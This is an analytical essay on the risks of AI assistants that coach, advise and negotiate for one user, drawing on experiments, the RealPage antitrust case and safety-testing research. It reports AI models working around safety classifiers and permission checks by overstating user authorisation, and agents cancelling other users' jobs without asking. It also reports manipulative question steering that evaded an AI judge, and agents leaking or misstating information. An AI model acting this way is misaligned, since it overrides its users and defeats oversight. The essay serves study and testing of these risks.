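In one example, a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. The second pair costs $114 and is more comfortable, while the first costs $103 and is better in another respect. The system asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares most about comfort will say comfort. So will a shopper who cares most about the quality the question left out, as long as comfort matters more to them than battery life. Both answer honestly and get the second pair, which is the wrong choice for the shopper who cares most about the omitted quality.

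Li had a model write the question, then had the same model recommend a product in a separate step that didn't identify the sponsor.

| Instructions to the model writing the question | Sponsored product chosen |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful difference | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's | 70% |

The third instruction left shoppers worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none. The mild instruction changed nothing. The experiment shows that the method works if a company uses it on purpose, but provides no evidence that models adopt it on their own. It was small and artificial, with invented preferences and products built on a single template.

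This kind of steering would be hard to spot from the recommendation alone. An AI judge examined 20 of the deliberately steered cases and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five were clearly poor choices for them. It detected the problem only when it assessed whether the question covered the important differences. Few companies are known to have sold influence over questions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives one example, the sponsored follow-up questions that the AI search company Perplexity has reportedly phased out.

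Coaches ask many questions, so a combined assistant would have many opportunities to influence a user's decision through the questions it chooses. It might ask an employee whether she cares more about avoiding an argument or getting the negotiation over with, but not how much the money matters to her. Either answer would be a reason to accept an $84,000 offer.

### What combining the roles adds

None of these failures requires a combined system. The models that recommended expensive flights had not coached anyone, and the agents in PrincipalBench had only the information in their briefs. The conflict with the provider comes from who owns the system and how it earns money, so separating the roles would not remove it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes agents that advance the user's interests instead of a platform's.

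In the interaction formula, let the harm be a worse deal for the user, A a history of coaching, and B an instruction to favour the provider. The flight experiments measured something close to R(B), which was already high. Nobody has measured R(A and B), so the interaction could raise or lower the risk. If the coaching history included the employee's money troubles, the model might push her less, as many models did with poorer travellers, or it might use that information to choose the argument she would find hardest to resist.

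The conflict with the employer is different because combining roles may cause some of the failures. The best evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.7, since the training that seems to have made it a better negotiator also made it less honest. Using separate models for the two roles would, in principle, avoid that problem. The agents that mistook their own principals for opponents are weaker evidence. A system that only negotiates from a fixed brief would seldom risk making that mistake, while one that also coaches could risk it in every private conversation. But labelling the messages prevented most of these mistakes, and a provider usually knows which conversation is with the user.

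Combining roles mainly exposes more people to the bias that sponsorship already causes, and exposes each of them more often. Someone who uses a biased chatbot to book a flight may overpay once, but if she also relies on it for help with her salary, savings and rent, the bias can affect all three.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a field experiment that would randomly assign real shoppers to an agent that works for the buyer, the same agent instructed to sell for the merchant, or a specialist sales model, all with the same tools. If the first two agents also coached half of their shoppers beforehand, researchers could see whether the sales instruction harms shoppers more when the agent has already coached them.

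## What changes when one system serves many parties

A provider that serves the employee may also serve the people she deals with. Suppose her employer uses the same product to run pay reviews, her colleagues use it to prepare for theirs, and a rival company uses it to decide what to offer her. She could end up worse off even if each assistant acted in its own user's interest.

This could happen in three ways. The other side could learn the lowest offer she would accept or how her negotiator tends to bargain. The two companies could get the same advice on pay and stop competing for her. Or her employer could pay for a better model than she can afford.

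### The same provider on both sides

The provider in this example knows the minimum salary the employee would accept, $80,000, and the maximum her employer would pay, $100,000. It can store these figures separately, but two agents that run on one model still negotiate in similar ways. The employer's agent could test a guess that her minimum is $80,000 by working out what it would ask for with that minimum and comparing the result with the offer it has received. An employer that faces the same model in a hundred pay reviews can also learn how it negotiates, while each employee sees only one negotiation.

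A provider could instead use both limits openly and settle halfway, at $90,000. This would be quick and would pay her more than the $84,000 she might otherwise get. But the rule rewards lying. If she claimed a minimum of $90,000, the halfway point would be $95,000. Each dollar she adds to her claimed minimum gets her another 50 cents, until her claim passes her employer's stated limit and the deal fails. Her employer has the same reason to understate what it would pay.

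Someone who has used the system as a coach is at a disadvantage here. The employer gives its agent a limit chosen for the negotiation, whereas she told her coach her real limit weeks earlier, when she had no reason to misstate it. Yang and Nyarko's AI interviewer mostly avoided this problem because it interviewed both sides only after they had agreed on a price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real market in which one provider's AI represented both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got a Claude agent with a $100 budget and instructions based on the interview. The agents bargained for a week without consulting anyone. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. People rated the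 deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other).

So one provider can act for both sides without obvious trouble, at least when colleagues are trading items with a median price of $12. The experiment compared models rather than providers, so it can't show whether agents from different companies would have reached different prices. One exchange suggests a reason to check. An agent buying 19 ping-pong balls for $3 said they were a gift for itself, which its user had allowed, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Little money was at stake, but an employee negotiating with her employer would not want her agent to go easy on the employer's agent because they were the same model.

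### Better and worse models

Anthropic also ran a second experiment without telling the participants. It ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

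The people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus did (4.06 compared with 4.05). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, so the employee may not be able to make up for a weaker model by asking it to be tough.

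The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models and has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive model is worth paying for. But a different experiment also suggests this. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models from several companies bargain with one another over electronics, cars and homes. It compared mismatched pairs with a pair in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study. The weak models in the mismatched pairs were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models.

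| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average price, compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | 1% to 2% higher |
| Strong | Weak | 7% to 14% lower |

The choice of model mattered much more for sellers than for buyers. The employee is selling her work, so a weak model might cost her more than it would cost her employer. But the pattern may not carry over to pay, because every product in the experiment had a list price that both sides could see, and most salaries have no such price. The average price was also about $1.4 million, so homes dominate these percentages. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

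Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that buyers' agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of that gap arises because an agent with a small budget can only close a deal at a large discount. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford, despite instructions to get the lowest one. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price.

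An employee's low minimum, like a large budget, makes more offers acceptable. Having the $80,000 figure might therefore lead her negotiator to settle early, even if it never reveals the number.

A provider that serves both sides can also profit from the difference in capability between its models. If an employer upgrades to a better model, an employee negotiating with it has a reason to upgrade too. Once both have upgraded, much of the employer's advantage disappears, and both are paying the provider more.

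### Rivals who take the same advice

Companies that share an advisor could hold down the employee's pay without learning anything about her or speaking to each other. Suppose her employer would pay up to $100,000 to keep her and the rival company would pay up to $92,000 to hire her. If they compete, her employer has to offer slightly more than $92,000. If the shared system advises both companies to offer $84,000 and they do, she loses about $8,000 a year and her employer saves it. The rival gains nothing this time but may save money on the next employee.

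In the amended complaint *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the US Department of Justice and ten states accused the software company RealPage of arranging something similar for landlords. No court has tried the allegations.

According to the complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private data every day, including the rents on signed leases and how many apartments would soon be empty. RealPage combined the data and sent each landlord a daily recommended rent. By its own estimate, it had at least 80% of the market for this kind of software.

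The software allegedly used rivals' leases to calculate a minimum and maximum rent for each type of apartment, and would recommend rents above the maximum but never below the minimum. If the minimum was $1,900, it would not recommend $1,800 even to a landlord with a half-empty building, although a landlord competing for tenants might well have tried it. The equivalent for pay would be an advisor that never recommended a salary above what rival employers already paid.

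The complaint alleges that RealPage also made its advice hard to refuse. A property manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time and give a business reason for each. RealPage assigned most landlords a human pricing advisor, who reviewed the rejections and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. In at least 683 zip codes, the same advisor was responsible for properties that different landlords managed.

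The software could also accept its own recommendations, within default limits of a 3% change per day and 8% per week. On a $2,000 apartment, that is as much as $160 in a week. RealPage's training material described "creating enough trust" that clients would eventually let the software accept every recommendation. Critics of combined assistants worry about the same shift from trusted advisor to delegate, although RealPage's clients were professionals and the company allegedly planned each step.

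It is hard to tell how much the software moved rents. Landlords' final prices were within 1% of the recommendation 40% to 50% of the time, and within 5% more than 85% of the time. The second figure could overstate the software's influence, because an experienced manager might come within 5% of a sensible recommendation without seeing it. The acceptance rate could also understate that influence, because the complaint alleges that rivals' data still affected the prices of individual apartments after a manager had rejected the main recommendation.

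The landlords also allegedly coordinated without the software, by phoning and emailing one another about renewals and discounts and by holding a video call that covered pricing, which more than 100 people joined. Landlords who were already sharing their plans might have kept rents high without the algorithm. Employers who just happen to use the same AI assistant would not have this history, so a shared advisor alone may have less effect than the RealPage case suggests.

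### RealPage's defence and the settlement

RealPage denies any wrongdoing. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argues that its use of combined, anonymised data led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments, because the data included the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents. There is some logic to this, since a landlord who sees only advertised rents may overestimate what rivals charge and set the rent too high. But his argument doesn't explain why the software would not recommend a rent below the minimum. The complaint also alleges that clients of the advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy.

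The federal government settled with RealPage in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms.

| Allegation | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| The software used rivals' private data to price apartments | Prices may draw only on public data and the owner's own private data, with narrow exceptions |
| RealPage trained its models on rivals' recent leases | Private training data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
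| Recommendations could exceed the maximum but not fall below the minimum | The software must allow equal movement in both directions, and the landlord sets the limit |
| RealPage pushed clients to accept recommendations automatically | Each landlord chooses its own settings, and RealPage may not require or reward acceptance |
| One advisor served competing landlords | Advisors may not disclose other owners' private data |

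A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the settlement's terms last seven years unless the government ends them early. RealPage paid no penalty and says the settlement mostly commits it to changes it was already making.

Most of the settlement's terms deal with private data, but one covers estimates made without it. When a building has too little history of its own, RealPage can estimate demand with a "synthetic curve", which it creates without any private data. The settlement stops competing owners from using the same curve. The Department of Justice therefore seems to accept that a shared estimate can align rents even when it contains no private data. A general AI assistant could have the same effect on pay, because two companies that ask it what to pay an analyst may get the same figure even if neither has told it anything about its own pay.

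Critics doubt the terms go far enough. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked how the terms would prevent coordination if RealPage could still recommend above-market rents. The government had itself alleged that the recommendations raised market prices even when landlords did not accept them.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that a court has since refused to dismiss the states' case. A court has also approved settlements of nearly $360 million in a separate private lawsuit brought by renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Payments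 of that size suggest that the defendants thought a trial would be risky or expensive, but they don't establish that the software raised rents.

### When sharing an agent helps

Landlords presumably bought the software because they expected it to help them. People who share an agent can benefit without conspiring, because separate agents often interfere with one another.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had their own agent. In one set of scenarios, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and the agents had to move someone else's routine appointment to make room.

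The table shows results for two Claude models, with separate agents that could message one another. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The last row gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
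|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Time to test and merge code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar, with the facts spread over several calls | 70.2% | 84.6% | 44.8% | 59.6% |

In a fourth set of scenarios, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

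Some of the separate agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Other agents acted too soon, often committing the whole group to a food order or a trip before reading a message that contained someone's request. In more than half of the Claude groups' attempts, agents also made unfounded claims about people.

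These failures could be avoided while keeping the agents separate. In groups of four and eight, separate agents with a lead agent that ranked the computing jobs by value did better than one agent serving everyone. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. However, the single agent did not have those instructions and might also have improved with them.

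A better result for the group can also hide a worse one for some of its members. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per attempt. Attempts with this interference usually scored higher than attempts at the same scenario without it. The total rose because the agents cut lower-value jobs, but the users who lost those jobs would be unlikely to think the system had served them well.

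### Coordination and collusion

The single agent in these experiments and the software in the RealPage complaint both collected facts from people who would otherwise have acted separately, and used them to steer what everyone did. They differed in where the group's gain came from. At the clinic, it came from using the calendar better, and the score counted the displaced patient as well as the urgent one. If landlords gained from higher rents, the money came from renters, who were not the software's clients.

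Sharing an agent is therefore most dangerous when its users would otherwise compete for the same customers or workers. If the employee and two colleagues all want the same week off, one agent can find a compromise, and nobody outside the group loses anything. If it tells all three to refuse any salary below $95,000, they gain at the employer's expense, as they would through a union, though union members know they are acting together. If it tells competing employers what salary to offer, they gain at the expense of workers like her.

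The calendars and deadlines that users share with the agent mostly help the group avoid waste, while prices, limits and plans for future offers can help it avoid competing. The type of information is only a rough guide, because a deadline can also weaken someone's bargaining position.

An agent that serves everyone affected can still produce an unfair result. Suppose one agent serves the employer and all three colleagues, and has $12,000 to divide among the colleagues' raises. If it aims to get everyone to accept, it will give the least to the colleague who admitted that a salary of $76,000 would be enough, and more to those who confided less. The raises total $12,000 however the agent divides the money, so a score based on the total would not reveal the unfairness.

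RealPage's defence is in effect that its software reduced waste. Looking at rents and vacancies together could test this. If combining landlords' data mainly corrected their mistakes, they should have filled more apartments at lower rents. If combining the data mainly weakened competition, rents should have risen, and landlords should have been more willing to leave apartments empty. The federal case settled before a court could weigh that evidence at trial, but a court may still do so in the states' case.

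## Whether testing the whole finds what testing the parts misses

Testers have to run the roles together to find out what they do in combination, and then separate them to see which connection causes the harm.

### Eight versions of one assistant

If the coach, advisor and negotiator can each be on or off, there are eight conditions, from no AI to the complete product. Testers would run the same pay negotiation many times in each condition and count how often one harm happened. In this example, the harm is again that the employer learns the employee would accept $80,000, and the provider will not release anything that leaks this in more than 10% of negotiations. The rates are invented.

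| Coach | Advisor | Negotiator | Employer learns her minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 2% |
| On | Off | Off | 3% |
| Off | On | Off | 2% |
| Off | Off | On | 4% |
| On | On | Off | 3% |
| On | Off | On | 8% |
| Off | On | On | 5% |
| On | On | On | 20% |

Every role passes alone and every pair passes too, but the complete product fails.

The same formula gives the two-way interaction risk for each pair of roles when the third role is off. The risk is 8 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 3 percentage points for the coach and negotiator, 1 point for the advisor and negotiator, and zero for the coach and advisor.

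The three-way interaction risk is whatever these effects leave unexplained. The baseline is 2%, the separate roles add 3 points and the pairs add 4, so the complete product should leak in 9% of negotiations. It leaks in 20%, so the three-way interaction risk is 11 points. With C, A and N for the three roles, the general formula is

I₃ = R(CAN) − R(CA) − R(CN) − R(AN) + R(C) + R(A) + R(N) − R(none)

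which gives 20 − 3 − 8 − 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 − 2 = 11.

This could happen, for example, if the coach marks her minimum as confidential in its notes, the advisor copies the figure into a bargaining plan without the mark, and the negotiator quotes the plan to her employer. Testers who tried only the coach and the negotiator would measure an interaction of 3 points. With the advisor on, the interaction between the same two roles is 14 points (20 − 3 − 5 + 2).

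Testers also have to decide what switching off a role removes. If switching off the coach also removes the $80,000 figure, the test partly measures the effect of knowing the figure, which has little to do with coaching. Testers could separate the two effects by having the employee enter the same facts on a form when the coach is off.

The results will also vary by chance, and adding and subtracting eight rates combines their errors. With 100 negotiations per condition, the 95% confidence interval for those 11 points would run from about −2 to 24, so there might be no interaction. With 400 per condition, it would run from about 5 to 17. Eight conditions of that size would require 3,200 negotiations, which is manageable when models play both sides but very expensive with real people.

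### What whole-system tests have found

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of self-updating agents under eight conditions. A harness is the software around a model, including its memory, instructions and tools. The researchers combined updates to different parts of the harness, and kept a set of three updates only if the agent stayed safe and useful in all seven conditions with fewer than three switched on. They then tested the agent with all three switched on.

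On banking tasks, 15 of 138 such sets failed. On tasks from ten occupations, including law and medicine, 3 of 578 did. Testing updates singly or in pairs would not have caught these failures. But the banking sets all used variants of one refund task, with the same memory update and tool, so the 15 failures may be closer to one failure found 15 times. The researchers used only one model, Qwen3-32B, and did not try to estimate how common such failures are.

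Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested agents in simulated companies, where the agents had different jobs that are closer to social roles. In one test, five customer-service agents could each give a customer credit up to their own limit, while the company capped the total. Their combined credit exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs.

In another test, an agent passed a colleague's question to a specialist agent with access to restricted files. Restricted information reached the colleague in 70 of 90 runs. In the 30 human-resources runs, the agents never revealed anyone's pay but revealed performance ratings in 21, so checking only for leaked salaries would have missed these leaks.

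In a third test, a manager personally favoured a discount that no committee had approved. As agents passed this information along, they sometimes changed it to say that the discount had been approved. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misinformed the customer about the status of the request. An error appeared along the way in 96 cases, but the agents corrected 60 of these before the email went out, so testing the parts can overstate a risk as well as miss one.

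These are failure rates for complete workflows, like the one in the last row of the invented table. Without rates for the other seven rows, it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the combination.

### Too many combinations

Each added capability doubles the number of combinations. Three capabilities allow 8, ten allow 1,024 and twenty allow more than a million. Testing only pairs and triples of twenty capabilities would reduce this to 1,330 combinations, but would miss any failure that requires four or more.

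Persistent memory makes this worse. An agent with ten memories, ten skills and ten tools has 1,300 possible combinations of two or three items, each of a different kind. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, one more memory adds 120. An assistant that remembers something from every coaching session would add at least that many each time.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a more encouraging mathematical result for a single product. If someone has written down every rule about which capabilities lead to which, the paper's method can check one product in time proportional to the total size of those rules. Adding a rule requires only one more check of the same kind.

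Listing every minimal unsafe set, meaning one that becomes safe if any capability is removed, is much harder. Suppose a leak requires ten things, and the system can get each in two ways, such as finding her minimum in the coach's notes or in her inbox. Those 20 capabilities form 1,024 (2¹⁰) minimal unsafe sets.

The fast check in Spera's paper can also be used to decide whether a given set is minimal. A tester can check the set, then check it again with each capability removed in turn, which takes 11 quick checks for a set of ten. Spera also claims that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast method probably does not exist. That claim can't be right as stated unless most computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard.

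Spera also shows that detecting whether a combination produces new capabilities is P-complete. This means the problem can be solved quickly, but dividing the work among many processors probably would not speed it up much. Spera treats this as a formal reason why testing components separately is not enough. But the result is about computing speed, and the simpler example of a coach and a negotiator already shows why separate tests are not enough.

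One dangerous rule can also make many pairs of products unsafe. *Safety as Computation*, a 2026 paper on the same framework, gives a minimum of 2^(k−1) − 1 unsafe pairs for a rule with k preconditions, because there are that many ways to divide the preconditions between two systems. A rule with ten preconditions would therefore make at least 511 pairs unsafe. A provider would do better to check what a connected product can do than to keep a list of products that must never be connected.

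For language models, the larger problem is that nobody has a complete list of a model's rules, and even a complete list would not show how often the model follows each one.

### Slow harms and simulated people

Some harms take longer to appear than most tests last. The employee may not discover until next year's pay review that she can no longer negotiate without the system. A confession that the coach stores in March may be harmless until September, when the provider lets the assistant make phone calls. Reid and colleagues warn that short tests can miss behaviour that emerges as agents adapt to one another.

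Longer tests usually need simulated users, who have no money at stake and do not grow attached to a coach. This limits what the tests can prove. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model had been trying to influence simulated people.

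Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. If the negotiator leaks in 2% of simulated negotiations and the factor is 5, the provider should plan for 10%. This is a sensible precaution for failures that the simulation produces, but it doesn't help with failures that never appear there, because multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero. It is also hard to know what the factor should be for a person who has confided in a system for months.

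### Where to look first

Testers can narrow the search by mapping where the system combines private information, contact with outsiders and authority to act. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) supports this approach, since it attributes agents' risks more to how tools, data and context combine than to individual tool calls. For the employee's assistant, testers might derive four tests from the map.

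| Connection | Why it is risky | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Coach's notes to negotiator | The negotiator knows her minimum and can write to her employer | The employer asks for the lowest salary she would take |
| Advisor's plan to negotiator | The plan may repeat a confidence without marking it as one | The employer asks how the negotiator chose its figure |
| Coach's notes to the power to accept offers | The system knows she dreads conflict and can end the argument | The employer becomes unpleasant and offers $84,000 |
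| Negotiator's record to advisor | The advisor may defend the negotiator's mistakes | She asks whether a final offer of $88,000 is fair |

Testers would run each test with the connection open and closed, keeping everything else the same. They would also include a final offer of $82,000 that the negotiator should bring to her, so that a system could not pass by withholding or refusing everything.

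*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) recommends a similar order of work for agents that use tools. Its method first describes unsafe patterns in general terms and then turns them into specific tests, because there are far fewer patterns than possible tests. The patterns cover mistakes in looking something up, acting on it and checking whether the action worked. For example, an agent might find two people with the same name and pick one without asking.

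Software can do some of the mapping. Wang and colleagues built a checker that compares a newly installed skill with the existing ones in less than a millisecond, but it covers only the ten combinations from their survey and raises many false alarms.

The tests need repeating when the product changes, including when its model is replaced. Reid and colleagues write that adding a tool, or even rewording an agent's instructions, effectively creates a different agent. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 pairings of models and harnesses and found that safety depended on the pairing, so a good result for a model in one product may not hold in another. A provider could repeat the relevant tests whenever the assistant starts storing a new kind of information or gains a new way to contact people, since repeating every test after every coaching session would be impractical.

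### What assessors test now

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute recommend four stages of testing. For the employee's assistant, the first would use simple simulated negotiations, and the second would run the complete product in a realistic but isolated environment. The third would be a small, closely supervised pilot with real users, and the fourth would be a full release with monitoring. Each stage exposes people to more risk, so testers should investigate any result that contradicts an earlier stage before going further. A pilot can be misleading, because close human supervision may prevent problems that appear once it is relaxed.

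This is the most useful published plan for testing a combined assistant, but Reid and colleagues wrote it for agents that cooperate within one organisation. It concentrates on how agents affect one another and leaves out negotiations with outsiders. A provider would have to add tests involving an employee who trusts her coach and an employer who wants to know the least she would accept.

Developers publish much longer assessments of their models. Anthropic's September card covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, alignment and the model's welfare. Its contents list has headings for mental health, influence campaigns and groups of agents, but none for a system that negotiates for a user who has confided in it. The heading for groups of agents is under capabilities, not safety. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November card under headings that are also divided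 by risk area.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on catastrophic and systemic risks, as California and the European Union define them. That is a reasonable priority for a company whose models might help someone build a weapon, but an employee's loss of $11,000 a year is far too small to qualify.

Developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The format would suit a combined assistant because each claim needs its own support. The claim "The employer will not learn her minimum" would need evidence from the complete product, and a reviewer could reject the argument if it cited only separate tests of the coach and the negotiator.

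No published system card, safety case or staged assessment appears to test a coach, an advisor and a negotiator both separately and together. Ma and colleagues come closest, but their agents work for a company and none coaches anyone. Providers may have run such tests privately.

### Cost, and monitoring after release

A provider can reuse whole-system tests on its next product, even if it can't reuse the results, because the kinds of failure seem to generalise. Four of the five kinds that Ma and colleagues tested for occurred in all ten models in the comparison. The failure rates may not generalise. None of the models they tested was safest across all five kinds of failure, and a model's rank on one was a weak guide to its rank on another (the average correlation was 0.36). A provider could fairly object that whole-system tests cost too much and reveal too little about the next product,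 and these results partly support the second objection.

The tests can also show what to fix. After Ma and colleagues changed the workflows, the original failures returned in only 3 of 100 new runs, with 20 runs for each kind of failure. That is a large improvement, although a kind of failure that didn't recur in its 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. An AI auditor reported 30 other findings in the repaired workflows. On review, 14 were related risks, 14 were ordinary malfunctions and two were only possible problems.

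Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests miss. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on the pairs in which each update had been safe on its own.

| Method | Failures left, banking tasks (157 pairs) | Failures left, ten occupations (1,243 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 19 |
| Retest the whole agent after each update | 6 | 5 |
| Check every action before it takes effect | 1 | 0 |
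| Check only actions where mapped parts meet | 2 | 1 |

Retesting the whole agent prevented most failures, but it could reveal only interactions that came up during the tests. Checking actions as they happened did better. The selective version checked about a third of actions on the banking tasks and a quarter on the others, and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. That delay would hardly matter for an email to the employer but would be awkward on the phone.

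The monitor used the benchmark's own definition of a safety violation, an advantage that a real monitor would lack. A provider could write a similar rule against revealing $80,000, but would find it harder to write one against a poor settlement.

Monitoring is better suited than testing to finding rare failures. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 runs.

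But monitoring begins after real people are exposed to the risk, and a monitor that reads coaching sessions also gains access to what the employee said in confidence. Monitoring also can't show what would have happened if the roles had been separate. A trial could show this by randomly choosing half of the users who agree to take part, connecting the coach to the negotiator only for them, and comparing the salaries of the two groups. It could also measure the effect of weak settlements that no monitor can recognise in individual cases.

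## Whether separation, disclosure and duties of loyalty reduce the risk

If tests or monitoring show that a provider's coach makes its negotiator leak secrets or settle early, the provider could separate the two roles, tell the employee about the conflict, or accept a legal duty to put her interests first. Banks, law firms and financial advisers have tried all three, and researchers have measured some of the results.

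### Barriers inside a firm

A professional firm whose clients have opposing interests may set up an information barrier, using rules, locked files and separate staff to keep one team from learning what another knows. Dividing an AI assistant's memory by role serves the same purpose.

Courts have doubted that information barriers inside a firm work. In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998), the accountancy firm KPMG had learned a great deal about the finances of a member of Brunei's royal family while helping him with a private lawsuit. Brunei's investment agency then hired KPMG for an investigation in which that knowledge could be used against him. KPMG assigned different staff and set up a barrier, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, barred the firm from doing the work. The judges assumed that information moves around inside a firm unless the firm proves otherwise, and they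 had little faith in a barrier built for one case between people used to working together.

Similarly, under the American Bar Association's model rules, one lawyer's conflict of interest generally counts as the whole firm's. One lawyer at a firm therefore can't negotiate for the employee while another negotiates for her employer, unless both clients give informed consent.

Research on banks suggests that information barriers within a company can fail. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information Flows within Financial Conglomerates*, studied mutual funds that belonged to the same group as a bank. The funds traded profitably in the shares of companies that had just borrowed from that bank, even though a barrier was supposed to separate the funds from the bank. The information seemed to travel through personal acquaintance and between nearby offices.

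Barriers can still change behaviour. In 2003, ten large investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and separate their analysts from their bankers, to settle claims that the analysts had praised companies to win banking business from them. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that afterwards, analysts whose firm did a company's banking were no more likely than other analysts to recommend its shares, but they remained reluctant to criticise it. Analysts' recommendations as a whole also became less informative.

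Software should be better than people at keeping the coach's information from the negotiator. Human colleagues can let things slip in conversation, but a software negotiator can be denied access to the coach's notes, and a log can show which records it read. This separation doesn't remove any conflict of interest created by the provider's fee, and the employee can still tell the negotiator what she told the coach.

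### Separate products and separate owners

Stronger forms of separation deal with more of these problems.

| Arrangement | How her minimum could still reach the negotiator | Does the coach's owner profit if she uses the negotiator? |
|---|---|---|
| One product with divided memory | The barrier fails, or she repeats the figure | Yes |
| Two products from one company | The company links her accounts, or she repeats the figure | Yes |
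| Products from two companies | She repeats the figure or connects her inbox | Only if one company pays the other for referrals |

Separate ownership is the only arrangement that removes the incentive for self-referral, and a referral fee would bring that incentive back. American law bans most payments for referring patients in federal health programmes, so a rule requiring separate owners would probably need a similar ban. Even with both rules, an independent negotiator could still charge only for completed deals.

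Separation may also make a negotiator represent its user less well, because it has less information about her. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents traded books for employees after chatting with each of them for about five minutes. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. A user could provide much of the missing information by choosing what to tell her negotiator.

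### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure costs a provider less than separating the roles, because it could leave the product as it is and tell the employee, "We earn a fee if you accept an offer." She could then discount the product's advice. But she would need to know how much to discount it, and the disclosure may also change how the adviser behaves.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each had an adviser, another participant who could examine the jar more closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid for the estimator's accuracy, while others were paid more when the estimator guessed high. In half of the pairs with this conflict of interest, the estimator knew how the adviser was paid.

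| How the adviser was paid | Adviser's average suggestion | Estimator's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

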